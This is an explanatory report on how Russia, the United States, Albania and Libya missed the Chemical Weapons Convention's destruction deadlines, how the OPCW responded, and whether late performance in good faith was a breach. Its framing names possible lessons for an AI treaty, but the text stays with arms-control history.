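# The missed destruction deadlines of the Chemical Weapons Convention and what they imply for AI treaty timelines

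## What the convention required and why Russia and the United States finished late

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) is a 1993 treaty that bans chemical weapons and requires members to destroy any they own. It entered into force on 29 April 1997 and now has 193 member states. Members that declared a stockpile, called possessor states, had ten years to destroy it and could ask for up to five more. Russia and the United States, which together held more than nine-tenths of everything declared, missed both deadlines by years. The treaty remained in force, and both states eventually finished. Their lateness is relevant to proposals for an AI treaty, a binding agreement between states that would limit the development of advanced AI or the computing power behind it. Its drafters would also have to set deadlines for work that no state has done before.

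The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the convention from The Hague. Every member has a vote in its main body, the Conference of the States Parties. A 41-member Executive Council handles concerns about compliance and makes recommendations to the Conference. The inspectors and other professional staff work in a Technical Secretariat under a Director-General.

### Bans at once, destruction in stages

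Most of the convention's prohibitions, including those on using, producing and acquiring chemical weapons, applied from the day the treaty bound a state. States had longer to destroy the weapons they already had, because destruction requires specialised plants and hardly any existed in 1993. *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014), a legal analysis of the episode, describes this arrangement as an immediate ban on use and acquisition coupled with phased destruction.

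The convention's annex on verification sets the timetable, in the part that the OPCW publishes as *A. Declarations*. It allows five years for destroying unfilled munitions and weapons based on less dangerous chemicals. It allows ten years, with interim targets, for Category 1 weapons, which use the most dangerous chemicals: nerve agents such as sarin and VX, and mustard, which blisters the skin and lungs. Nearly everything that Russia and the United States declared fell into Category 1. A possessor state had to destroy at least 1 per cent of its Category 1 weapons by the end of year three, 20 per cent by the end of year five, 45 per cent by the end of year seven, and all of them by the end of year ten, which made the original deadline 29 April 2007.

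Under the schedule, a state could meet every interim deadline for seven years and still have more than half its stockpile to destroy in the last three. The drafters chose a slow start because they wanted states to gain experience as they went and did not want any state to feel less secure during the process.

A state that expected to miss the original deadline could request an extension. It had to apply to the Executive Council within nine years of the convention's entry into force, giving its reasons, the length of extension it wanted and a detailed plan for the remaining work. The Conference then decided, on the Council's recommendation, whether to grant the request. Any extension had to be "the minimum necessary", the Council had to attach conditions, and the state had to report on its progress every 90 days. The new deadline could be no later than 29 April 2012, fifteen years after entry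 into force, and only a change to the treaty could move that limit.

The convention allowed an extension largely because of Russia. In *Train Wreck* (2013), a long study of the American delay and its legal status, the law professor David Koplow quotes what the American negotiator Stephen Ledogar told the Senate. Russian diplomats had warned that a ten-year deadline would be difficult to meet. The compromise kept the deadline and made an extension "an unlikely, but not entirely impossible event".

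The convention let states choose how to destroy their weapons, but it banned dumping at sea, burial and open-pit burning, and required them to give the highest priority to protecting people and the environment. Possessor states therefore had a treaty duty to destroy their weapons safely as well as on time.

### How late they were

Russia declared just under 40,000 metric tonnes of chemical weapons and the United States about 28,000. Larger figures for the American stockpile are usually in US short tons of 2,000 pounds. Koplow notes that many sources give 31,500 tons, which is roughly 28,600 tonnes. *Fulfilling the Humane Promise of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Green, Moulton and Parthemore, 2023) gives "more than 30,000 tons".

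The OPCW confirmed that Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons on 27 September 2017 (OPCW, 2017) and that the United States destroyed its last declared munition on 7 July 2023 (OPCW, 2023).

| | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Declared stockpile | 39,967 tonnes | about 28,000 tonnes |
| Share destroyed by the end of 2011 | about 60% | about 90% |
| Destruction completed | 27 September 2017 | 7 July 2023 |
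| Overrun against the original deadline (29 April 2007) | 10 years 5 months | 16 years 2 months |
| Overrun against the final extended deadline (29 April 2012) | 5 years 5 months | 11 years 2 months |

By 2011 the United States had destroyed about nine-tenths of its stockpile and Russia about three-fifths, but the United States finished almost six years after Russia.

The Russian percentages should be read with some caution. The Arms Control Association's *Russia, U.S. Lag on Chemical Arms Deadline* cites an American official who said that Moscow and the OPCW had negotiated special procedures that gave Russia credit earlier in the destruction process. At one site, according to the disarmament specialist Paul Walker, Russia received credit for neutralising nerve agent while the bomb casings that had held it were still intact.

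No possessor state met the original deadline, not even those with small stockpiles. Albania, which had only 16 tonnes, was the first to finish, but it was about ten weeks late, reportedly because its incinerator had burned out. South Korea and India, with about 2,000 tonnes each, finished in 2008 and 2009, within the extensions that the Conference had given them.

### The American delay

Congress ordered the destruction of the US chemical weapons stockpile in 1985, before any treaty required it. Officials expected the job to take nine years and cost $1.7 billion. The Army had already tried neutralisation, which breaks the agent down by chemical reaction, but found it slow, expensive and hazardous. It chose incineration instead and in 1990 began burning weapons on Johnston Atoll in the Pacific. In 1994 a Pentagon official, Harold Smith, told senators that the convention's timetable was "technically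 well within our grasp". He added that nobody could predict the effects of permits and litigation, which did go on to delay the work.

People who lived near the depots did not want incinerators. Craig Williams, a cabinetmaker and Vietnam veteran, lived five miles from the Blue Grass depot in Kentucky, where the Army announced plans in 1984 to burn nerve agent. According to the Salt Lake Tribune's *U.S. is destroying the last of its once-vast chemical weapons arsenal* (2023), he and his neighbours asked what would come out of the smokestack, got no answers, and began to lobby lawmakers and recruit their own experts. The Army resisted, citing National Academy of Sciences findings that incineration was safe, but activists eventually blocked incinerators in four states. In 1997 the GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in *Chemical Weapons and Materiel* that the lack of agreement with states and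 localities over the method had slowed progress and left the schedule uncertain.

The same local fears kept the Army from destroying the weapons at fewer sites. It had considered building only three incinerators on the mainland and bringing the weapons to them by road or rail, but in 1994 Congress prohibited moving chemical weapons out of the state where they were stored. Every depot therefore needed its own plant, with its own permits and long period of testing. The ban was still causing delays in 2010, when the Pentagon concluded that shipping the remaining weapons to existing incinerators was the only option with a reasonable chance of finishing by 2017.

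In September 1996, Congress set up a programme to find alternatives to incineration for assembled weapons, which still contain their explosives. The Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report* (2022) gives the dates that followed. The department awarded the contract for a neutralisation plant at the Pueblo depot in Colorado in September 2002, and for one at Blue Grass in June 2003, less than four years before the original deadline. Pueblo's main plant did not start work until September 2016, and a year later it stopped for nine months. The main plant at Blue Grass opened in January 2020. The department had to report serious cost overruns to Congress in 2006, 2010 and 2017.

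Much of this time went on making new technology work. "We had to figure it out as we went," an engineer at Pueblo told The Salt Lake Tribune. The plant there diluted mustard agent in hot water and then used bacteria to break down what remained. As late as the end of 2022, its engineers were installing a new system for draining mortar rounds. At Blue Grass, the designers planned to neutralise the nerve agent, then treat the leftover liquid with water at very high temperature and pressure. The programme dropped that second step in 2020 and trucked the liquid to Texas, where a contractor burned it.

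Pueblo and Blue Grass together held only about a tenth of the American stockpile, but they account for the entire eleven-year overrun. The other seven sites had all finished by 21 January 2012, three months before the final extended deadline. The United States then destroyed none of its stockpile until March 2015, because neither depot's new plant was ready.

Problems other than opposition to incineration also caused delays. Some munitions were leaking or corroded, and in some the liquid agent had partly solidified. An accident closed the largest incinerator, at Tooele in Utah, from July 2002 to March 2003. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Army rearranged its schedule to deal first with the stocks that terrorists could most easily reach. Koplow also quotes the auditors, who wrote in 2003 that the programme "remains in turmoil" and blamed poor leadership and planning.

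### The Russian delay

Russia's main problem was money. In 1989 the Soviet Union estimated that destroying its stockpile would cost $5–6 billion. It collapsed two years later, leaving Russia with the weapons and an economy in crisis. Russia destroyed nothing under the convention until December 2002, when its first plant, at Gorny in the Saratov region, began work. It had destroyed 1 per cent of the stockpile by April 2003, a year after it should have passed 20 per cent. By April 2006, a year before the original deadline, it had destroyed less than 3 per cent, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical Weapons Deadlines Extended*.

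Foreign governments paid for much of the early work. The United States gave about $1 billion towards a plant at Shchuchye, through a programme for securing and dismantling former Soviet weapons. Germany contributed $475 million, and Canada and Britain gave smaller sums. Russia gave a lower total, saying in 2012 that it had received $970 million, about 48 per cent of what donors had promised. Donors complained of Russian secrecy, and the two sides argued over who would be liable for an accident. The Daily Herald (2017) reported that Russia came to fund the work from its own budget as its economy recovered.

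After that, Russia opened plants faster. Interfax's *Russia completes scrapping chemical weapons* lists two openings in 2006 and one each in 2008, 2009 and 2010. The seventh and last plant, at Kizner, opened in 2013, after the final extended deadline. Because Russia had chosen to build a plant at each storage site, it could not have met that deadline however well the other six performed.

Russia then overtook the United States. Walker's explanation, reported in *Russia Destroys Last Chemical Weapons* (Sanders-Zakre, 2017), is that Russia kept its agents in large tanks without explosives or propellants, whereas more of the American stockpile had explosive parts. That can only be part of the answer, since Russia had filled shells to deal with too. Russia had also chosen neutralisation from the start, so it never had to change methods halfway.

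### What it cost

The Arms Control Association's *The Final Push for U.S. Chemical Weapons Demilitarization* puts spending on the American programme since 1986 at more than $41.7 billion, adjusted for inflation. That is about $1.5 million per tonne of agent.

The Russian total is less certain. In March 2017 the head of the state disarmament commission put it at over 330 billion roubles, according to Interfax's *Russia spends over 330 bln rubles to scrap chemical weapons* (2017). Six months later the industry minister told President Putin that almost 300 billion roubles from the federal budget had gone to the destruction facilities alone, according to the Kremlin's *Chemical disarmament completed in Russia* (2017). Press reports converted the minister's figure to "more than $5 billion", which is probably too low, because in 2012 Russia had already estimated its spending at $5.7 billion, before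 the rouble lost much of its value. On any of these figures, the United States spent several times as much on a smaller stockpile.

### The extensions of 2006

By 2003 American officials could see they would miss the original deadline. Russia and the United States both asked for the longest extension the convention allowed, and on 8 December 2006 the Conference moved their deadlines to 29 April 2012. In return, both countries agreed to let members of the Executive Council visit each of their destruction facilities, starting in 2008.

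The United States had already told the other members that it would have destroyed only about two-thirds of its stockpile by the new date. In November 2006, weeks before the vote, the Pentagon announced that Pueblo would finish in 2020 and Blue Grass in 2023, and Blue Grass did finish that year. But the fifteen-year cap prevented the Conference from granting a longer extension, so it could only grant one that everyone knew was too short or grant none.

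The United States received only one five-year extension, although some later accounts mention more. Rozei (2023), in *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*, counts two. The later dates were planned completion dates that the late states set for themselves under a 2011 OPCW decision.

Koplow thinks the negotiators who set the timetable misjudged politics more than technology. Experts in the early 1990s were confident that ten years would be enough and thought the extra five would probably not be needed. They did not allow for local opposition to destruction plants, or NIMBY ("not in my back yard"). Koplow writes that "if NIMBY had not intervened, the deadline could probably have been met."

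That is plausible for the final extended deadline. The incinerators finished before it, and the Army would have needed fewer of them if Congress had let it move the weapons. It is less plausible for the original deadline, which the last incinerator missed by almost five years, although permit disputes had slowed the incinerators too. It hardly fits Russia, where the obstacle was a shortage of money that Russian diplomats had warned about during the treaty negotiations.

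## How the OPCW handled the missed deadline

### Albania in 2007

Albania was the only possessor state to run past the original deadline without an extension. It had joined the convention in 1994 but acknowledged only in 2003 that it owned any chemical weapons. In October 2006 it asked for more time to meet the interim targets, but it never asked to extend the final deadline. On 27 April 2007, two days before that deadline, it told the Executive Council that it would be late. It could no longer get an extension, because the cut-off for requests had passed a year earlier. Masahiko Asada, who took part in negotiating the convention, concludes in *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that Albania "technically violated" its obligation. Asada adds that the breakdown of Albania's incinerator may have counted as *force majeure*, an event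 beyond a state's control that excuses noncompliance.

When the Council met in late June, Albania was eight weeks late and nearly finished. OPCW's *Report of the Executive Council on the Performance of Its Activities* (2007) records that the Council repeated its concern, formally asked Albania to redress the situation by finishing "without any further delay", and told it to keep members informed. The Council imposed no penalty. It also called the case exceptional, ruled that it would set no precedent, and added that it did not affect the deadlines the Conference had just extended for other states.

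Albania finished destroying its chemical weapons by 11 July, according to OPCW (2009). Tirana Times' *Albania becomes first to destroy all its chemical weapons* (2007) quotes the OPCW's statement from that week, which hailed Albania as the first nation to do so "completely and verifiably". The quoted part does not criticize Albania. The Director-General later visited the country and accepted a medal from the defence minister. On the same trip, he reminded members of the "crucial deadline" of April 2012 (OPCW, 2007).

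### The search for a legal route

The United States itself raised the problem in its 2006 request for an extension, suggesting that the Council might take up the expected overrun "closer to the deadline". The Council did little about it for three years. In October 2009 Brazil proposed a dialogue on how to deal with delays past 2012, according to an American diplomatic cable in Scoop's *Cablegate*, and informal consultations began in January 2010. The consultations moved slowly, and OPCW's *Report of the Executive Council on the Performance of Its Activities* (2011) shows that in May 2011 their subject was still "how and when to initiate discussion".

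That month the Council's chairperson reported on three possible routes: a simplified change to the treaty, the article on sanctions, and the Council's general power to address concerns about compliance.

The convention's simplified change procedure was poorly suited to extending the deadline. If the Council recommends a change and no member objects, it takes effect 180 days after the Director-General notifies members of its approval. But the procedure covers only administrative and technical matters in the treaty's annexes. A disarmament deadline is hard to classify as either, and the basic ten-year limit is in Article IV of the treaty itself, where the procedure does not apply. In late 2010 the Conference had also warned against any action that would lead to rewriting or reinterpreting the convention. Time was short as well. A change approved at the Conference's next meeting, in December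 2011, would have taken effect about a month after the final extended deadline.

A formal amendment could have changed Article IV, but the convention makes amendments hard to pass. More than half of all members must vote in favour, none may vote against, and every state that voted in favour must then ratify the amendment. With 188 members in 2011, that meant at least 95 national ratifications in less than a year. Iran, which wanted the OPCW to treat the delays as non-compliance, could have blocked an amendment by voting against it.

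Article XII, the sanctions article, allows the Conference to suspend a member's rights and privileges and to refer particularly grave cases to the United Nations. Suspension normally comes after the Council has asked a state to correct a problem by a specified time and the state has failed to do so. Asada points out that the Council had made no such request to Russia, the United States or Libya, which was also going to be late. It had asked Albania to correct its much smaller delay, but without naming a date. The Council did not consider Article XII a viable option. One ambassador to the OPCW, interviewed for the Arms Control Association's *CWC Parties Wrestle With 2012 Deadline*, called sanctions "counterproductive". Russia and the United States could also have used their vetoes if a case had been referred to the Security Council.

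The remaining option was Article VIII, paragraph 36, under which the Council takes up a concern about compliance, consults the states involved and can refer the matter to the Conference with recommendations. The Council could use it before the deadline expired and without finding that any state had broken the treaty. It had already done so for Albania, although that case was not supposed to set a precedent.

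The Conference then needed authority to impose measures that the convention does not mention, so it relied on its general powers to promote the convention's purpose, oversee its implementation and ensure compliance. Asada recalls that it had stretched such powers before, in 2002, when it cited its general competence over "any questions, matters or issues" within the convention's scope to dismiss the Director-General, José Bustani. An international tribunal set the dismissal aside because Bustani had not had a fair hearing, but it accepted that the Conference's competence was broad.

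Peter Goosen, the South African ambassador who chaired the Council from May 2011, worked with delegations on a text that almost everyone except Iran supported by September. The OPCW usually decides by consensus, and the ambassador who spoke to the Arms Control Association remembered the break with that custom over Bustani as "traumatic". But he thought it more dangerous to reach April 2012 with nothing agreed and have the "finger pointing" begin in earnest.

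### The decision of December 2011

The Conference adopted decision C-16/DEC.11 on 1 December 2011, five months before the final extended deadline. OPCW's *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011) gives the full text. The decision's measures would apply only if the Director-General reported that a state had missed the deadline. The Council would meet to hear that report immediately after the deadline expired.

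A state that missed the deadline had to finish destroying its weapons "in the shortest time possible", under the same inspections as before. It had to give the Council a detailed plan, with the quantities it would destroy each year, the plants it would use and a planned completion date. The Council would "consider and note" the plan, but the decision gave it no power to reject a date as too distant. In 2006, by contrast, Russia and the United States had needed the Conference's approval for their extensions.

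Each late state had to report to every regular Council session, three or four times a year, and brief members in a closed meeting. It had to describe any steps it was taking to speed up the work or overcome problems. The Director-General reported separately to the same sessions, using what OPCW inspectors had seen at the plants, so members did not have to rely on the late states' accounts. The Conference would review progress every year, and in more depth at the five-yearly reviews of the whole treaty.

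The decision made the Council's existing visits to destruction plants annual, alternating between Russia and the United States, with a visit to Libya every two years. It also added meetings with officials in the capitals and, where possible, with members of parliament, who could influence budgets. The late states still had to pay for both destruction and inspection. The decision set no consequence for missing a planned completion date.

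The vote was 101 to 1, with Iran against. According to OPCW (2011), 131 members attended the session, so about thirty voted neither for nor against. In the Arms Control Association's *Accord Reached on CWC's 2012 Deadline*, Sergey Batsanov, a former Soviet and Russian negotiator of the convention, said that members had little desire to punish the two large possessors, which were being "allowed and encouraged to do their job, the sooner the better".

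Iran made four objections to the decision, which Asada reproduces. It wanted the decision to recognise a situation of non-compliance, report it to the United Nations as a threat to peace, set a very short time limit for destroying the remaining weapons, and convene a special conference to review progress. Members partly met two of these demands. The Director-General would raise the delays in his report to a committee of the UN General Assembly, and the annual Conference would hold designated review meetings.

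Iran was right that the timetable was open-ended, because the text set no final date and let each late state choose its own. But Iran's motives were open to question. Its ambassador attacked the United States in his opening speech and did not mention Russia, which had much more left to destroy. Batsanov thought the dissent had more to do with the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme.

### Planned dates and actual dates

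The three states submitted their plans in 2012. Only the United States finished by its planned completion date.

| | Planned completion date | Destruction completed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | September 2023 | 7 July 2023 | about two months early |
| Libya | December 2016 | November 2017 | about 11 months late |
| Russia | December 2015 | 27 September 2017 | about 21 months late |

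The United States met its target partly because the date was cautious. In the autumn of 2011 its target was still 2021. The plan it submitted in 2012 moved the date to 2023, and the Council could only note the plan.

Russia had chosen its date in 2010, when some experts already doubted it. In December 2014 it announced that work at its last plant, Kizner, would continue until the end of 2020. It said it would finish as fast as it could, but "based on the actual economic situation as it unfolds", according to the statement quoted in *Russia Extends Chemical Arms Timetable* (Horner, 2015). It finished more than three years early. The date chosen in 2010 was therefore too optimistic, and the 2020 date was much too pessimistic.

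In Libya, a heating unit broke down in February 2011, civil war began, and UN sanctions blocked the replacement part. By then Libya had destroyed about half of its most dangerous agents and 40 per cent of the rest. It resumed work in April 2013 and finished destroying its mustard agent in early 2014, but hundreds of tonnes of precursor chemicals, the ingredients for chemical weapons, remained in a country at war. In August 2016 a Danish-led operation shipped them out with the Security Council's authorisation, and a plant in Germany finished destroying them in November 2017.

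### Whether reporting sped up destruction

From the reports, members knew about the problem more than a year before Russia missed its planned completion date, and they had an explanation they could question. Council representatives visited Russia in April 2014, and Viktor Kholstov, a senior Russian official, told them why Kizner was behind. Some munitions at other plants had proved slow and expensive to destroy, so Russia had moved money to those plants from Kizner, delaying its construction. New safety rules had caused further delay. In July Russia told the Council that work would continue beyond 2015, and in December it gave the new date.

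There is less evidence that the reports sped up destruction. The United States had destroyed 90 per cent of its stockpile when its delegation addressed the Council just after the April 2012 deadline, and the figure was the same in December 2014, after two and a half years of reporting. Reports could not make untested equipment work, and in Libya the decisive steps were shipping the chemicals out of the country and using a foreign plant.

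Russia's finish ahead of its 2020 date is better evidence that the reporting had an effect, since it continued throughout. But the same reporting was in place when Russia fell behind its 2015 date, so it alone cannot explain why the work later went faster than planned. In its own statement, Russia tied the pace to its economy.

Diplomats may also have pushed for more money or faster construction in private. The late states briefed other members in closed meetings, and CBW Events noted that the Third Review Conference, in 2013, held the first classified session at any review conference. The public evidence supports only the conclusion that the arrangement kept the delays visible and gave each government a regular occasion to explain them.

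### Comparison with the Montreal Protocol

Asada calls the OPCW's approach an informal non-compliance procedure, meaning a process that brings a state back into compliance without first accusing it of wrongdoing. The best-known model is the procedure under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A state that cannot meet its obligations despite its "best, bona fide efforts" can report itself, and other members or the treaty's secretariat can also raise a case. A committee examines the reasons and recommends a response to the full membership, which can offer technical and financial help, issue a caution, or suspend some of the state's rights under the treaty.

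Russia also went through that procedure. In 1994 it asked the Montreal Protocol's members for a grace period, and the committee treated the request as a self-report. The members agreed on measures a few weeks before Russia's deadline, when Russia was not yet formally in non-compliance. The measures arguably restricted its trade in ozone-depleting substances, a rare use of the procedure for more than help and persuasion.

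The OPCW's decision resembles this. The late states admitted the problem themselves, members acted before the deadline passed, and the response consisted mainly of plans and reports. Both processes could begin without a finding of fault.

The OPCW offered no assistance with destruction. The convention makes each possessor pay for destroying its own weapons, and the 2011 decision repeated that rule. The convention's only article on assistance covers help for states under threat of chemical attack. Governments did help one another outside the decision, as donors had helped Russia, and in March 2012 the Council urged members to assist Libya. By 2011 neither Russia nor the United States depended on foreign money, but a poorer state with a large stockpile would have been in a much worse position.

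The Montreal procedure also lets members move from help to a caution and then to suspension. The 2011 decision had no such steps. If a state missed its planned completion date, members could ask for another explanation or turn to the sanctions article, which they had already judged unworkable.

The OPCW did not make its method permanent either. Asada recalls no discussion of a non-compliance procedure in the final stage of the treaty negotiations, and suggests the drafters may have thought the provision for extensions was enough. They could have left it to members to create a procedure later. The parties to the Basel Convention, which governs trade in hazardous waste, did this after that treaty was in force, using a general power to set up subsidiary bodies.

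The OPCW continued to deal with cases separately. In February 2012 the Council endorsed a joint plan by China and Japan, with its own terms, for destroying weapons that Japanese forces had abandoned in China. Their destruction was also going to miss the April deadline. The December 2011 decision covered only Libya, Russia and the United States, and none of them has had a declared stockpile left to report on since July 2023.

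## Whether being late in good faith was still a breach

Accounts of the missed deadlines often describe Russia and the United States as late but in good-faith compliance. This description includes a claim about motive, that neither state was trying to keep its chemical weapons, and a legal claim, that both were still doing what the treaty required. The claim about motive can be true even if the legal claim is false.

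### Lateness, non-compliance, material breach and bad faith

A state can be late without breaking the convention. India and South Korea missed their original deadlines but complied by finishing within their extensions. Iraq still had chemical weapons in two bombed bunkers after April 2012, but it was not breaking the convention either, as Asada points out in *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Iraq joined in 2009, and a state that joins so late must destroy its weapons "as soon as possible", on a timetable set by the Council.

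Non-compliance means failing to do what a treaty requires, whatever the reason. Russia, Libya and the United States became non-compliant when the final extended deadline passed, because they still had weapons and the convention allowed no further extension.

Material breach is a narrower category than breach. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that sets general rules for treaties, defines it as violating a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose of the treaty". If a breach is material, the other parties can unanimously suspend or end the treaty, either entirely or only with the offender. A "specially affected" state can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. Any party can suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes the position of every other party. Koplow notes that states have rarely tested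 these terms.

Bad faith depends on intent. Koplow's example is Muammar Gaddafi's Libya, which deliberately hid usable chemical weapons from the OPCW. Russia and the United States, by contrast, were open about being late and gained no military advantage from it. The Vienna Convention requires states to perform their treaties in good faith, but that duty governs how they perform and does not release them from performing.

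### The case for a material breach

Koplow makes the fullest case that the United States committed a material breach. He starts with the importance of the timetable. Destruction appears in the convention's title and preamble, and the OPCW has called it the most important obligation in the treaty. The negotiators gave it a detailed schedule and wrote that the deadline could "in no case" run past fifteen years. Koplow argues that they could hardly have done more to make the schedule part of the bargain.

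One reply is that the treaty's purpose was to eliminate chemical weapons and the schedule only measured progress. Rogelio Pfirter, a former Director-General of the OPCW, said that members need not make the treaty's success "dependent on any particular date". Paul Walker went further in a 2011 interview with the Arms Control Association, saying that Russia and the United States were working "in very good faith", that the deadline "was arbitrary to begin with", and that the dispute was "a tempest in a teapot". Koplow answers that the negotiators could have set looser dates and chose not to.

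Walker had a point, since no technical fact dictated a deadline of ten or fifteen years. But states can bind themselves to an arbitrary date, and missing it is then non-compliance. The arbitrariness matters only to whether the date was essential, and Article 60 is awkwardly worded on this point. Read literally, it makes any violation of an essential provision a material breach, however minor the violation. On that reading, even Albania's ten-week delay might have been a material breach, which few governments would accept.

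If seriousness counts too, the American case is mixed. The tenth of the US stockpile that remained in 2012 was larger than the entire original stockpile of any member except Russia, and it took eleven more years to destroy. Koplow adds that Washington would never let Iran or North Korea defend an illegal nuclear arsenal on the similar ground that it was tiny compared with the American or Russian one. But Koplow concedes that the delay did not endanger any other member's security. It is therefore reasonable but contestable to call the delay a material breach, though non-compliance itself is beyond serious dispute.

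Koplow argues that a party that misses a deadline in good faith can still be in breach, because Article 60 contains no test of intent. Good faith is relevant, but a large and persistent failure can deprive the other parties of what they bargained for.

### Why the usual excuses do not fit

International law excuses some failures to perform a treaty. Koplow considers three possible excuses and rejects all of them for the United States.

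A state can invoke impossibility only when something indispensable to carrying out the treaty has been permanently lost. In 1997 the International Court of Justice refused to excuse Hungary on this ground for abandoning a joint project with Slovakia on the Danube, even though the project had become much less economic. The United States could have destroyed its weapons faster by spending more, managing the programme better, burning the last weapons or moving them to working incinerators. According to Koplow, American officials therefore promised to work as fast as "practicable" and avoided saying "possible".

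A state can invoke changed circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change and it radically transforms what they still have to do. The negotiators foresaw delays, which is why they allowed extensions and capped them. Congress, not the convention, required the search for alternatives that led the United States to switch from incineration to neutralisation at the last two depots. A state cannot use its own laws to justify breaking a treaty.

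*Force majeure* covers events beyond a state's control that leave it no choice. The American delays, which Koplow calls "self-inflicted wounds", would not qualify. Nor would Russia's shortage of money, because the UN's International Law Commission excludes political or economic crises that merely make an obligation harder to meet. The excuse is more plausible for the smaller possessors. Asada thinks it might apply to Albania and to Libya, where sanctions and civil war kept the work from restarting in time after an equipment breakdown.

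### The argument from safety

American officials also defended the delay by citing the convention's own rule that safety comes first. They said that developing new technology under that rule, with international inspectors watching, had taken longer than anyone expected.

This defence has more support in the text than the general excuses do. The convention requires each state to destroy its weapons under its own national standards for safety and emissions. If American standards ruled out finishing by 2012, it might seem that the convention could not have required the United States to meet that date.

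Koplow accepts that safety takes time but denies that this excuses a missed deadline. A state that joins a treaty has to meet all of its obligations together and cannot choose which to postpone. Otherwise any government could escape a disarmament deadline by writing very strict safety rules. Koplow doubts that the United States would tolerate that from another country.

The facts also weaken the defence. By Koplow's account, incineration proved safe and clean, so safety did not require the last two depots to wait for another method. Waiting also endangered people nearby, since stored weapons can leak, and in 2009 a tornado crossed the Blue Grass depot in Kentucky. Safety can justify pauses after accidents and long testing of new plants, but it explains only part of the eleven-year overrun.

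### Why the OPCW avoided the word

Koplow wanted the Council and the Conference to formally find each late state in breach, and wanted those states to admit it, apologise and pay the extra costs of inspection. The 2011 decision made them pay for inspection but did not require them to admit a breach. It referred to an "inability to fully meet" the deadline, for reasons "unrelated to the commitment" of the late states to destroying their weapons. It did not use the words "violate" or "breach".

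Asada thinks the Conference deliberately avoided accusing the late states of a breach, because an accusation would have defeated the purpose of an informal non-compliance procedure. On this reading, the Conference applied the convention without amending it and left the legal duty to destroy the weapons unchanged.

Koplow agrees that the members never consented to the delay or waived their objections to it. So on both readings, the planned completion dates did not replace the legal deadline of 29 April 2012. Koplow complains that the OPCW would not say so.

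The OPCW also had no clear power to rule a member non-compliant, unlike the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency. This was partly because American diplomats insisted during the negotiations that each state should judge compliance for itself. Iran could therefore call the delay non-compliance without the other members having to say anything.

Koplow argues for an open admission because of its effect on other states. Public criticism is one of the more useful of the few ways to enforce a treaty, and smaller states will find it harder to dismiss if a superpower accepts it. Before the 2012 deadline, American officials had reason to avoid bluntly forecasting failure, because doing so might have counted as an "anticipatory breach" and allowed other members to respond early. That reason no longer applied once the deadline had passed. Even so, a formal finding of material breach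 could have given a hostile government grounds to suspend its own obligations, which Koplow did not want any state to do.

### Syria: missed dates, concealment and use

Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The Council and the UN Security Council gave it a special timetable that required destruction to finish by mid-2014. Syria missed several dates for handing over its declared chemicals, and foreign facilities did not finish destroying them until January 2016. The OPCW did not suspend Syria's rights over those delays.

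Its later response was to chemical attacks and an incomplete declaration, not to missed deadlines. In 2020 OPCW investigators found that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks in March 2017. Syria and Russia denied the findings. Syria had declared 26 sites, and inspectors came to suspect about 100 more, according to i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026).

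In July 2020 the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the facilities behind the attacks. Syria did not comply, which met the condition for suspension that had been missing for Russia and the United States. In April 2021 France proposed suspending Syria's rights on behalf of 46 countries. The Oman Observer reported that the Conference agreed by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions and with Russia, China and Iran among those opposed. Syria was the first member penalized this way, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026).

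The suspension was meant to last until the Director-General reported that Syria had taken every step the Council had demanded, according to the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025). Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and its successor began working with inspectors. Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* says the Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, on a proposal that Qatar submitted and 66 other states co-sponsored. DW quotes the OPCW's reason, a "significant change in circumstances" since Assad's fall.

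Syria regained its vote before it had finished disarming. In May 2026 the OPCW had announced the discovery of dozens of chemical bombs and rockets that Assad's government never declared. At the session where Syria's rights were restored, the Council also approved plans for destroying some of the newly declared stockpile, Naharnet reported. Members were willing to reward a government for cooperating while it still had weapons to destroy. Good faith affected how the OPCW responded to a failure, but did not make the failure lawful.

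### Russia: the declared stockpile and what lay outside it

In September 2017, the OPCW confirmed only that Russia had destroyed everything it had declared. Inspectors can count weapons against a declaration much more easily than they can prove that the declaration is complete. Syria's declared chemicals were gone by 2016, a decade before its hidden bombs and rockets became known. Libya's concealed weapons also became known only after Gaddafi fell.

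The United States had doubts about Russia's compliance before either country finished destroying its chemical weapons. The *Condition (10)(C) Report* (2013), a US compliance report available from Iran Watch, lists Russia, Iran, Iraq and Libya as countries that raised compliance issues. Such doubts can be inconclusive. In the entry on Iran, the United States could not certify that Iran had no undeclared stockpile, but it also lacked the information to say that one existed.

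The evidence against Russia became stronger in March 2018, five months after it finished destroying its declared stockpile. Someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Britain identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents the Soviet Union had developed, and blamed Russian military intelligence. The OPCW confirmed what the chemical was but did not say who was responsible. In 2020 it confirmed that a Novichok agent had poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny.

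In December 2025 a British public inquiry into the death of Dawn Sturgess, who had handled a discarded bottle of the Salisbury poison, concluded that President Putin had authorised the attack on Skripal. In February 2026 Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden accused Russia of violating the convention, saying that laboratories had found epibatidine, a toxin that occurs in South American frogs, in samples from Navalny, who had died in a Russian prison two years earlier.

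The allegations from Ukraine concern different chemicals. In 2024 the United States accused Russian forces of using chloropicrin, a choking agent, and tear gas against Ukrainian troops. Dutch and German intelligence services said in July 2025 that such attacks were increasing. In three reports between November 2024 and June 2025, the OPCW said that samples from the front contained the tear gas CS, but it did not say who had used it. The convention bans CS as a method of warfare, although police forces use it legally.

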